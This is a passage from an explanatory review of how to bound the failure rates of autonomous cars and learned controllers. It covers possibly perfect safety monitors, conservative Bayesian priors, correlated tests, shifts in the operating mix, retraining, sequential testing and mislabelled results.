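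Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part. This is practical in a simulator, where developers can repeat the same replay procedure for each version and use importance sampling to find rare hazards. On the road, they would have to drive each version 3 million miles without an accident to establish a bound of one accident per million miles.

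### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is valid for one kind of monitor. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex and will fail occasionally. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail, however long it operates.

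One of them had helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was allowed at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that its design had no faults might have been credible.

Littlewood and Rushby prove their bound in a few steps:

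1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and is the same in every situation. It therefore gives no information about whether A will fail in this particular situation, and the two probabilities multiply.

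The result is

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The third step would not work with B's failure rate in place of its probability of imperfection. A failure of A suggests that the situation is difficult, so B is more likely to fail too, and the calculation would again have to include the covariance.

For a controller with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound:

accident rate ≤ hazard rate × P(monitor is imperfect) + rate of accidents from shared parts

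Shared parts include any sensors that the controller and the monitor both use. If the developer retrains the controller, the hazard rate changes, but the probability that the monitor is imperfect does not, because a perfect monitor averts every kind of hazard. The developer could then drive another 30,000 miles and keep the old probability for the monitor.

A 1% probability of imperfection, though, is an assessor's degree of belief that the monitor's design contains a fault, not a miss rate. If the hazard rate is one in 10,000 miles and there are no shared parts, the bound is one accident in a million miles, the same as in the opening example. But that bound averages two possibilities. There is a 99% probability that the monitor averts every hazard, and a 1% probability that it is faulty and may avert none, in which case the car has an accident every 10,000 miles. The same outcome would apply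 to every car in the fleet, as with a shared alarm threshold.

Assessors can base such a belief on the simplicity of the design, a formal specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for software of this kind, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing them. In their worked example, channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and channel B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, so the product of the two is one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, for a total of about two in 100,000. With better channels, the common causes would account for almost all of the total.

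The assessor's beliefs about the two channels can also be linked. Someone who sees the controller fail may suspect that its engineers misunderstood the task and so trust the monitor less. Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which does not assume independent beliefs. An assessor who is 95% sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million.

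### Why learned monitors do not qualify

Littlewood and Rushby note that a single failure during the final testing destroys a claim of perfection. The monitor's probability of imperfection is then 1, so the bound on the accident rate is no better than the hazard rate of a car without a monitor. A learned monitor has no specification against which anyone could prove it perfect, and its developers expect it to miss some hazards. If they calibrate it to miss 1% of hazards, they already know it is imperfect. The rule-based monitor in the Carla experiment is also imperfect, since it failed to prevent at least 24% of crashes at every stage. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also limit the simple product to a channel that may be perfect, then consider one that is only "quasi-perfect".

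Even a flawless program can be a poor monitor if it checks the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. Its monitoring software treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and took them as a sign that a data connection had failed. The roll rates were real, but the software reset the connection, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they fought to recover the aircraft. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had chosen a poor indicator of a failed connection. How well an indicator matches the real event varies between situations, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability, which a claim that the monitor is perfect cannot cover.

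A car designer could divide the monitor into a learned perception module, which locates obstacles, and a short program that brakes when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. Engineers might be able to prove the short program correct. If the two parts of the monitor share nothing with the controller, then

accident rate ≤ rate of hazards that the perception module misses + hazard rate × P(braking program is imperfect)

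The multiplication in the last term is valid, and retraining the controller does not change the probability in that term. But the rate of missed hazards still depends on which hazards the controller creates, so testers have to measure that rate with the current controller and the perception module running together. To show that the rate is at most one in a million miles, they would again need 3 million miles without a missed hazard.

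## Can evidence from before the tests reduce their number?

The failure-free rule requires 29,956 scenarios for a bound of one in 10,000, whether the example car is a student project or runs the tenth version of a controller with a long, clean record. An assessor who knows about that record might reasonably ask for fewer tests. Bayesian inference is the standard way to account for such knowledge.

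### Updating a belief about the failure rate

The assessor begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible values of the failure probability p. After n scenarios without a failure, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of such a run if that value is the true one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior distribution. Suppose the car fails either once in 100,000 scenarios or once in 1,000, and the assessor considers both equally likely. A run of 1,000 scenarios without a failure has a probability of 99% in the first case and 37% in the second, so the assessor should be 73% sure that the car fails only once in 100,000 scenarios.

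An assessor with no idea what p is might choose a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failure-free scenarios, the posterior probability that p is at most p0 is then

1 − (1 − p0)ⁿ⁺¹

For a bound of one in 100, this reaches 95% after 298 scenarios, one fewer than the failure-free rule requires. Reducing the number further requires real knowledge about the car.

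A danger of the method is that the reduction in tests can also come from the choice of a formula. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for an assessor without prior knowledge, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. With this prior, about 191 scenarios are enough, so the assessor runs a third fewer tests without having learned anything about the car.

A convenient curve can mislead more when it is fitted to a real belief, because it can add confidence the assessor never expressed. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that p is at most one in 100,000 and represents this with a curve that falls off exponentially, with 90% of its area below that value. All but one ten-billionth of the area then lies below one in 10,000. The curve therefore makes the assessor practically certain, before any tests, that p is below one in 10,000, although the stated belief left a 10% chance that p was above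 one in 100,000. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that such additions matter most when the tests produce few or no failures, because the data then do little to correct them.

### The worst prior that fits the belief

Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. In this example, that part is a 0.9 probability that p is at most one in 100,000. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim that p is at most one in 10,000.

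All of the 0.9 supports the claim, but a failure-free run is strongest evidence for the smallest values of p. The worst place for the 0.9 is therefore the top of its range, at exactly one in 100,000. The remaining 0.1 would also support the claim if it lay between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, so the worst prior puts it above one in 10,000. A failure-free run would soon rule out values far above that, so the worst place is just above it. After n failure-free scenarios, the posterior confidence is at least

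0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 scenarios and 99% after about 26,600. If θ is the prior belief, ε the value it refers to and c the required confidence, the number of scenarios is roughly

n = ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p0 − ε)

The saving shrinks quickly as the belief weakens:

| Prior belief that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | For 99% confidence |
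|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 18,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 26,600 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 35,700 |
| 50% | 32,700 | 51,100 |
| 10% | 57,100 | 75,500 |
| No prior (failure-free rule) | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For 95% confidence, an assessor who is less than about 56% sure of their prior belief needs more tests than the failure-free rule requires. The belief also has to concern a value well below the claimed bound. If the assessor were 90% sure only that p is at most one in 20,000, they would need about 14,900 scenarios instead of 8,300. No number of tests can support a bound below ε, because the worst prior puts no probability below ε.

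The result in the last row of the table is different in kind from the others. A car that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 scenarios has a 5% chance of passing the 29,956 tests of the failure-free rule, but a 44% chance of passing 8,300. The assessor accepts the higher chance because of the prior belief that the car is probably good. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs 19 to 1, so the tests only have to roughly double the odds.

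The resulting 95% is a probability about this particular car, but it holds only for people who shared the 90% belief before the tests. By the same formula, someone who started at 50% would be only 68% sure after the same 8,300 scenarios.

### A quarter of the miles

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. In their example, a company aims to build cars 100 times as safe as human drivers, and an assessor is 90% sure it has succeeded. The cars must then drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under the failure-free rule. Kalra and Paddock's 100 test cars would need about three years instead of twelve and a half. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the distance rises to 476 million miles.

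Zhao and colleagues conclude that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels now wanted is still an unsolved problem, and they do not argue that anyone has grounds for the 90% belief. The method is more practical when the target is modest. For a bound of one failure in 1,000 miles, a 90% belief that the rate is at most one in 10,000 reduces the required distance from about 3,000 miles to about 830.

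(Assessors who want a different kind of result, such as the probability that the car completes its next 1,000 trips, need a different worst prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show that reusing the worst prior from one question for another gives answers that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general solution for the probability of future operation without failure.)

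### After a failure

A single death changes which prior is worst for the car. The worst prior now places the 90% belief at the smallest value of p that the assessor considers possible, because a death would have been least likely there. The method therefore needs a lower limit on p. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the driving system is perfect.

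This lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ has no effect on the result as long as nobody dies, but a large effect after a death. Suppose that the cars complete their 69 million miles and then have a fatal crash, and that the company attributes the crash to bad luck, changes nothing and asks to continue testing. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the cars would need nearly 1.5 billion further miles without a death to support the same claim again. With a lower limit of 10⁻¹², they would need about 850 million. The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is extremely cautious, because at that rate it would take all the traffic in the United States more than 300 years to produce one such death.

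Zhao and colleagues also compare methods for a case with one death and a bound, p0, of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. Their method requires 3.9 billion miles, and a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. The classical figure they give, 243 million, comes from a test of whether the cars are safer than human drivers, which is an easier claim to support. To support the bound, the classical rule for one allowed failure, 4.74/p0, requires 1.15 billion miles, the same as the uniform prior.

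The type of failure can also matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows or overrides each decision of a controller. The assessor is 90% sure that the monitor's total error probability meets a target, and has a lower limit for that total. If the records show one failure but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm, further successes can restore the assessor's confidence. If they show that it was a miss, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero and no amount of further testing restores it. This is because the assessor's stated belief allows a prior under which a monitor that meets the target only ever raises false alarms, and under that prior one miss proves that the monitor does not meet the target.

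An assessor can avoid this by defending a separate lower limit for each type of failure, but may still need a large number of tests. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. It then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that ignores the type of failure would require. Ignoring the type of failure therefore makes the result more optimistic, even though the method is designed to be cautious.

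### No worse than the previous version

Developers of learned controllers often have a record for an earlier version, or for the same version in another city. Regulators in other fields already accept related arguments. American rules for medical devices refer to "substantial equivalence" with an existing device, and European railways use a similar principle. But these rules don't specify how much an old record should count when the equivalence is uncertain.

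In 2020, Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death. They kept the 90% belief that the old version met its target, and added a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. They assumed no direct belief about whether the new version met its target.

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
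|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt therefore adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, despite the old version's record. An assessor with independent grounds to be 90% confident that the new version meets its target could ignore the old record and require 69 million miles.

The reason is the worst prior, which allows for three possibilities: both versions meet the target, both are slightly worse than human drivers, or the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. Clean miles by the old version make the second possibility less likely but the third more likely. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the number of miles the new version needs.

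A 99% belief that a retrained neural network is no worse than the previous version would be hard to defend. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could support such a belief with accelerated simulation before each release, libraries of regression tests (which check that the network still succeeds where it did before) and limits on how training may change the network. These measures would find some new faults but could miss one that appears once in 100 million miles.

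The argument is easier to defend if only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. In their invented example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They take this as grounds for being 90% sure that the failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter. They also assume that, for each season, they are 80% sure the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They want to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

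Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises the confidence from 84% to 90%, and a longer winter record would add little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do not derive the 90% belief from the two percentages of adverse scenarios. Having fewer adverse scenarios does not necessarily mean having fewer failures. If the camera copes with rain but not with a low sun, for example, the car could fail more often in summer. In future work, they plan to base the belief on a measured comparison of the two seasons and to include software updates.

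### Extrapolating from earlier failures

Reliability growth models combine the failure records of many versions of a program. Like Butler and Finelli's projection from debugging records, they fit a curve to the program's failures as engineers repair its faults, and use the curve to predict the time until the next failure.

The prediction depends heavily on the curve. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the failure rate falls exponentially with use. In the Musa-Okumoto model, it falls in proportion to 1/(1 + cm), where m is the number of miles and c a constant. Suppose a car's failure rate falls from one in 1,000 miles to one in 10,000 over the first million miles. Both curves can match these two rates, but after five million miles, Goel-Okumoto predicts one failure in 100 million miles and Musa-Okumoto predicts one in 46,000.

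In a 2019 study, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to 528 disengagements of Waymo test cars over 51 months in California. A disengagement occurs when control of the car passes to its human driver. The models' predictions differed, and most of them consistently overestimated or underestimated the distance to the next disengagement. Correcting each model for its past errors brought the predictions closer together. The study's best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

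They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A company needs to know the failure rate after its latest update, which may have broken the trend. The model's forecast cannot reflect this until the next failure, and if failures are rare, the car may have carried passengers for a long time by then. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues repeated that growth models are especially problematic for highly reliable software, and can be badly wrong even about a system for which they are usually accurate.

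Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so the number of disengagements can fall faster than the number of dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues think a growth model might supply a prior belief for the conservative method if developers first remove the irrelevant disengagements from the data and add the missed dangers. Predictions the model makes with 99% confidence would also need to have been right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

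### Where a 90% belief could come from

Salako and Muhammad (2026) distinguish the target that engineers set for a monitor from the assessor's belief that the monitor meets it. They suggest basing this belief on independent tests, robustness analyses, the quality of the development process and experience with comparable systems. Experts would turn this evidence into a probability through a formal interview procedure, as they did for American nuclear risk assessments. The procedure opens their judgement to scrutiny, but Salako and Muhammad do not claim that it reveals a true prior. If experts still defend different values, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each value. In the earlier example, the assessor would report 95% for experts who start at 90% and 68% for those who start at 50%.

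For a learned controller, each source of evidence from before the tests has a weakness that the tests were supposed to remove. Suppose an assessor relies on simulation to be 90% sure that a car fails in at most one of 100,000 real scenarios. The assessor must then be at least 90% sure that the simulator misses failures in at most one of 100,000 scenarios. Showing this by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on the road would take hundreds of thousands of road scenarios.

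The development process is evidence only if its earlier products turned out well. To show with 90% confidence that at least nine in ten controllers from the same process meet the target, a developer would need 22 earlier controllers that all met it. Showing that one controller met the target, at 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 failure-free scenarios, ten times as many as the failure-free rule requires for the new car's weaker claim. A company with a large fleet might collect that many in normal service for one controller, but is unlikely to do so for 22.

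Zhao and colleagues are most hopeful about simple safety systems without learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. But confidence in such a system, like confidence in Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect channel, does not cover hazards that a learned perception module misses.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong belief if they are independent. Suppose that good simulation results, a careful development process and a clean record for the previous version are independent, and that each is twice as likely for a good controller as for a bad one. Together they raise even odds that the controller is good to 8 to 1, a belief of 89%. But the same team often produced all three with the same simulator and similar training data. A hazard that is absent from that data may also be absent from the simulator, and may have been rare on the roads where the previous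 version drove. All three could then be misleading for the same reason, and together they would justify a belief much lower than 89%.

Recent work has improved the calculations more than the evidence for the prior beliefs used in them. The 2026 papers by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues and by Salako and Muhammad both use illustrative priors, not priors established for a real car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce road testing for driver-assistance and automated driving systems, using automatic emergency braking as its example. For each approach, it examines whether the saving can be quantified, what threatens the approach's validity, which steps are missing and whether the approach works without access to the system's internals. Every approach had missing steps or other substantial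 shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests.

A developer can also use a moderate belief to limit the size of a first release. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for staged deployment, in which a company starts with a few cars and calculates a conservative probability that they will operate without a failure for a short period. If no failure occurs, the company repeats the calculation with the new evidence and adds more cars. This does not reduce the number of miles needed for a given claim, but if the initial belief was wrong, the company may find out while only a few cars are on the road.

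## When do the calculations stop being valid?

The test lengths in the earlier sections depend on five assumptions: the tests are independent of one another, they come from the same mix of situations as actual use, the system stays the same, the testers fix their plan in advance, and every verdict of pass or failure is correct. Road testing a learned controller can easily violate several of these at once. The resulting bound can then be wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand, and the test results may not reveal the error.

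### Tests that fail together

Suppose testers collect 100,000 scenarios by making 1,000 drives of 100 scenarios each. The scenarios in a drive share the same weather, light and route, so their results are related. If the correlation between results within a drive is 0.1, the variance of the average failure rate is larger than for independent scenarios by a factor of

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

For estimating an average rate, the 100,000 scenarios therefore carry as much information as about 9,200 independent ones.

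*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists reasons why failures cluster. The inputs that make a program fail often lie close together, so a machine that moves into such a region stays there for a while. A first failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Conditions can also get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

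If the test produces no failures, the correlation alone does not determine how much information the testers lose. Suppose that a few drives are bad and that the car fails in 10% of the scenarios in each of them. The correlation is then about 0.1, and 1,000 clean drives support a bound of only one in 3,300. This is ten times weaker than the bound of one in 33,000 that the failure-free rule gives for 100,000 independent scenarios. Now suppose that nine-tenths of the failures are isolated and the rest come from drives in which the car fails every time. The correlation is about the same, but the bound is one in 30,000. Testers with a clean record cannot tell which case applies, or even estimate the correlation, because they have no failures to examine.

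Testers can fix this by sampling and counting whole drives. If 1,000 independent drives have no failures, the testers have 95% confidence that the car fails in at most 0.3% of drives. The share of scenarios that fail cannot exceed the share of drives with a failure, so 0.3% is also a bound per scenario. This bound is 100 times weaker than the failure-free rule's figure, but it holds however failures cluster within drives. The drives must still be independent of each other, and 1,000 drives during the same dry fortnight would not be independent.

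Salako and Zhao instead build the doubt about independence into the calculation. Their model has two unknowns: the probability p that a random scenario fails, and the probability λ that a scenario fails if the one before it did. After a success, a new run of failures begins with probability

p(1 − λ)/(1 − p)

If the scenarios are independent, λ equals p. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so for the same overall failure rate, new runs begin a tenth as often as independent failures would. The number of failure-free scenarios needed to support a bound of one in 10,000 then grows from 30,000 to 300,000.

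Salako and Zhao find that a clean record can give less confidence than a record with some failures. Suppose an assessor thinks the car being tested is equally likely to be any of three kinds. The good car fails in one scenario per 100,000 on average, and its failures are independent. The two bad cars each fail in one per 1,000 on average, but one has independent failures and the other fails in runs that average 1,000 failures. A record of 100,000 clean scenarios practically rules out the bad car with independent failures. But the bad car with long runs has a 90% chance of producing such a record, and the good car only 37%, so the assessor's probability that the car is good falls from 33% to 29%. If the record had included a single isolated failure, that probability would have risen to over 99.9%, because the car with long runs hardly ever fails just once. Salako and Zhao conclude that an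 assessor who starts with too little confidence should not begin such testing.

### Tests in one place, use in another

A bound on the failure rate applies to the mix of situations in the tests. The total variation distance between two mixes is the most that the probability of any set of situations can differ between them. The situations in which the car fails are one such set, so the failure rate can differ between the two mixes by up to this distance.

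Suppose a car fails once in a million test scenarios, and the mix of scenarios in actual use differs from the test mix by a total variation distance of 0.001. If the added 0.1% of scenarios involve a new kind of roadworks where the car always fails, the real failure rate is about 1,000 times the tested one. If they instead involve pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, and the car fails once in 1,000 such scenarios, the failure rate still doubles.

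Detecting such a small shift takes a lot of data. If a class makes up 1% of driving, testers need about 38,000 recorded scenarios to estimate its share to within 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary drivers can record these scenarios, but the recordings go out of date. Zhao and colleagues list changes in the operational profile, such as new roads and roadworks, as an unsolved problem.

It is also hard to predict which changes will matter. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) changed the colours of objects in simulated tasks for robots that had learned from human demonstrations. The robots then did worse on two tasks and about the same on two others, for no obvious reason. They also tested a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts in an unfamiliar setting without other red objects, but in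 only four of 50 with another red object in view. The researchers propose testing directly in the new setting.

If testers know how the mix has changed, they can sometimes reweight old results instead. Wiesbrock describes a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about three to four, and with those weights both testers get 90.7%.

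Reweighting requires testers to know each class's share in actual use, to have some tests of every class, and to be able to assign each old test to its class. The failure rate also has to be roughly constant within each class, and Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly divide a real environment that finely in a systematic way. Reweighting also reduces precision. After reweighting, the first tester's 1,000 images give about as much precision as 335 representative ones, and the second tester's about as much as 465.

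The shares have to come from somewhere. Wiesbrock builds an operational profile for automatic trains in these steps:

1. List what can occur, such as weather, track and signals, and divide each property into classes. Wind, for example, can be calm, weak, moderate or strong.
2. State how often each class occurs overall.
3. Describe dependencies with functions that have only a few parameters, for example that there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days.
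4. Let an algorithm calculate a complete probability distribution from these statements.
5. Draw combinations of classes at random from this distribution, and choose exact values, such as the length of a section of track, uniformly within each class.

The third and fourth steps save a great deal of work. If a property depends on four others with five classes each, a modeller without these steps would have to specify 625 distributions by hand and revise them whenever a class changed.

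Wiesbrock explains how testers could check the profile against data, using descriptive statistics for the frequencies and correlation tests for the dependencies. He cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which even a rough statistical model did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which ignores how often each combination occurs. These results support using a rough profile rather than none, but they do not show that a profile for a railway or a city is accurate to within 0.001, which a claim of one failure in a million may require.

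For the most important classes, testers can set a separate bound for each, so that they do not need to know how common each class is. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that misses light-skinned people on the track once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one miss in 100 million cases, which may meet the requirement even though the detector is 200 times worse for dark-skinned people. Separate bounds would reveal this difference, and would still hold if the train ran where the population was different. However, each group would need its own full-length test.

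### A new version is a new system

Bensalem and colleagues point out that developers of learned components work iteratively to keep improving them, so the system under test rarely stays the same for long. Suppose Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars drive 22 million miles in a year without a failure, while the developers retrain the controller every month. Applied to the whole year, the failure-free rule bounds the average failure rate of the twelve versions at one in 7.3 million miles. The current version has driven only 1.8 million miles, which supports a bound of one failure in 610,000 miles. The earlier months cannot tighten that bound by themselves, because eleven perfect versions and a bad twelfth could have produced the same record.

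Some evidence remains valid after retraining. The frequencies of weather and traffic conditions do not depend on the controller, and neither does a proof about an unchanged braking program. A monitor's coverage does depend on the controller, as an earlier section showed. Testers can reuse old scenarios only if the developers have not trained on them or used them to choose between versions. Otherwise the new version may do better on those scenarios than on the road.

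The old version's failure record needs a further argument. One option is the belief that the new version is no worse, which the previous section covered. Another is a direct comparison, based on the same kind of inequality as for a simulator:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + probability that the new version fails where the old one passes

The last term cannot exceed the share of scenarios in which the two versions act differently. Testers can give both versions the same recorded images and compare their commands, without driving a car or judging whether a run was safe. If 3 million randomly drawn scenarios show no difference, the last term is at most one in a million with 95% confidence.

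Retraining changes almost every command slightly, so testers have to decide which differences matter. Small differences can also add up once the car leaves the recorded path. The comparison is therefore more useful after a small repair that leaves most commands untouched than after full retraining.

### Trying again until something passes

Frequent retraining also gives developers many attempts at the same test. If they test 20 unacceptable versions at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one passes can reach

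1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This can happen without dishonesty if the developers retrain after each failed test and test again. Dividing the permitted 5% risk equally among the versions, as for rival candidates, prevents it only if the developers know how many versions there will be. Otherwise, they can allow version k a risk of 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these risks never add up to more than 5%, however many versions there are. The first version then needs 3.7/p0 failure-free tests and the twentieth needs 9.0/p0, compared with 3.0/p0 for a version tested alone.

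Extending a single test has a similar effect. In the earlier example, one extension after a failure raised the 5% risk to 7.6%. If testers are also willing to extend the test after a second and third failure, the risk rises to about 11%. Vincent and colleagues warn against running trials until enough favourable results appear and advise testers to write down the number of trials and the sampling rule beforehand.

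A sequential test lets testers decide when to stop as results come in. In a simple version, they keep a score that starts at 1 and choose a value q below p0, such as p0/10. They multiply the score by (1 − q)/(1 − p0) after each pass and by q/p0 after each failure. If the car's failure probability p is p0 or more, the expected score never increases, and Ville's inequality implies that the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The testers can therefore check the score after every scenario and accept the car as soon as the score reaches 20, with 95% confidence that p is at most p0.

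| Failures so far | Tests needed if the testers had planned for exactly this many | Tests needed in the sequential test with q = p0/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p0 | 3.3/p0 |
| 1 | 4.7/p0 | 5.9/p0 |
| 2 | 6.3/p0 | 8.4/p0 |
| 5 | 10.5/p0 | 16.1/p0 |

The sequential test takes longer for any given number of failures, but the testers don't have to guess that number in advance. A car with a true failure rate of p0/10 will eventually pass, after 4.5/p0 scenarios on average. A car with a rate of p0/2 may never pass with this q, so testers who expect such a car should choose a q closer to p0.

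A confidence sequence applies the same idea to an estimate. Testers calculate a new interval after every trial, and with 95% confidence all the intervals contain the true rate. They can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

### Sequential tests on robots

Robotics researchers use sequential tests to compare controllers, because a person often has to reset the scene after every attempt. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed one such test, called STEP, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* They showed in simulation that repeating an ordinary fixed-length test after each new result raises the rate of false conclusions above the 5% limit.

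Before the robot moves, researchers using STEP set a maximum number of trials and divide the permitted risk of a false conclusion evenly among them. With 50 trials for each controller, each step gets 0.1%. A computer then considers every possible pair of success counts after each step and marks as many pairs as it can as grounds for stopping, while keeping the accumulated risk within the permitted amount.

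| Comparison | Success rates | Trials of each available | STEP decided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | no decision |
| The same carrot task, two controllers | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
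| Putting an aubergine in a basket, two controllers in simulation | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |

The ranges in the first two rows reflect different maximum numbers of trials, from 50 to 500. Reserving the right to continue to 500 therefore cost only a few extra trials when the difference was large. In the carrot tasks, STEP made no decision, and the researchers could have added trials without invalidating the result if they had reserved more at the start. Snyder and colleagues report up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods. (A later paper, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), extends sequential comparison to scores that give credit for partial success.)

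Comparing ten controllers with one another takes 45 tests, and dividing a 5% risk of error equally among them leaves about 0.1% for each, so each comparison needs more trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, reduce the number of trials by passing on the risk allotted to each decided comparison to those still undecided. They can also use a simulator to predict which pairs will be easy to tell apart, and give these more of the risk at the start. If the simulator is wrong, the ranking takes more trials, but the chance of any error stays within the limit. They report needing up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than existing methods with similar guarantees.

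Even with these savings, testing for rare failures takes many scenarios. Suppose one version of a car fails in one of every 10,000 scenarios and another fails in two. A fixed-length test needs about 185,000 scenarios per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. A sequential test that saved a third of those scenarios would still need more than 120,000 per version.

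### Results marked wrongly

In a long test, a program usually decides which runs count as failures. If it wrongly flags a share a of the good runs and overlooks a share m of the failures, the share of runs it reports as failures is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a car fails once in 100,000 scenarios, and the program that checks for failures wrongly flags one good run in 1,000. In 100,000 runs, the testers can expect one real failure and about 100 false alarms. They can correct this by having people review every flagged run, which is feasible for about 100 runs.

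Overlooked failures are harder to correct, because nobody can carefully review all the runs that passed. If the program that judges the runs overlooks half of the failures, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate that is twice as high, and the testers need 6/p0 scenarios instead of 3/p0. They can estimate the fraction it overlooks by testing it on known failures. If it recognises 29 out of 29, they have 95% confidence that it overlooks at most 10%, and they can compensate for that by running 11% more scenarios.

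This works only if the known failures resemble the unknown ones. A program that uses the car's perception to check whether the car came too close to a pedestrian will miss the same pedestrians the car misses. In a simulator, testers can use the true positions of all road users instead. On the road, they need a separate source, such as a collision sensor or an extra lidar whose data the controller does not receive.

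Careful people disagree about how to label some results. Bensalem and colleagues note that different people may label the same image differently, and that developers can remove the resulting error only by collecting and preparing the data better, not by training the network better. If reviewers disagree about whether to count one run in every 1,000 as a near miss, a reported rate of one near miss in 10,000 runs depends largely on who reviewed them. Reviewers can agree more easily on collisions, but collisions are rarer, so measuring their rate takes a longer test.

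## What do the records of deployed robotaxis establish?

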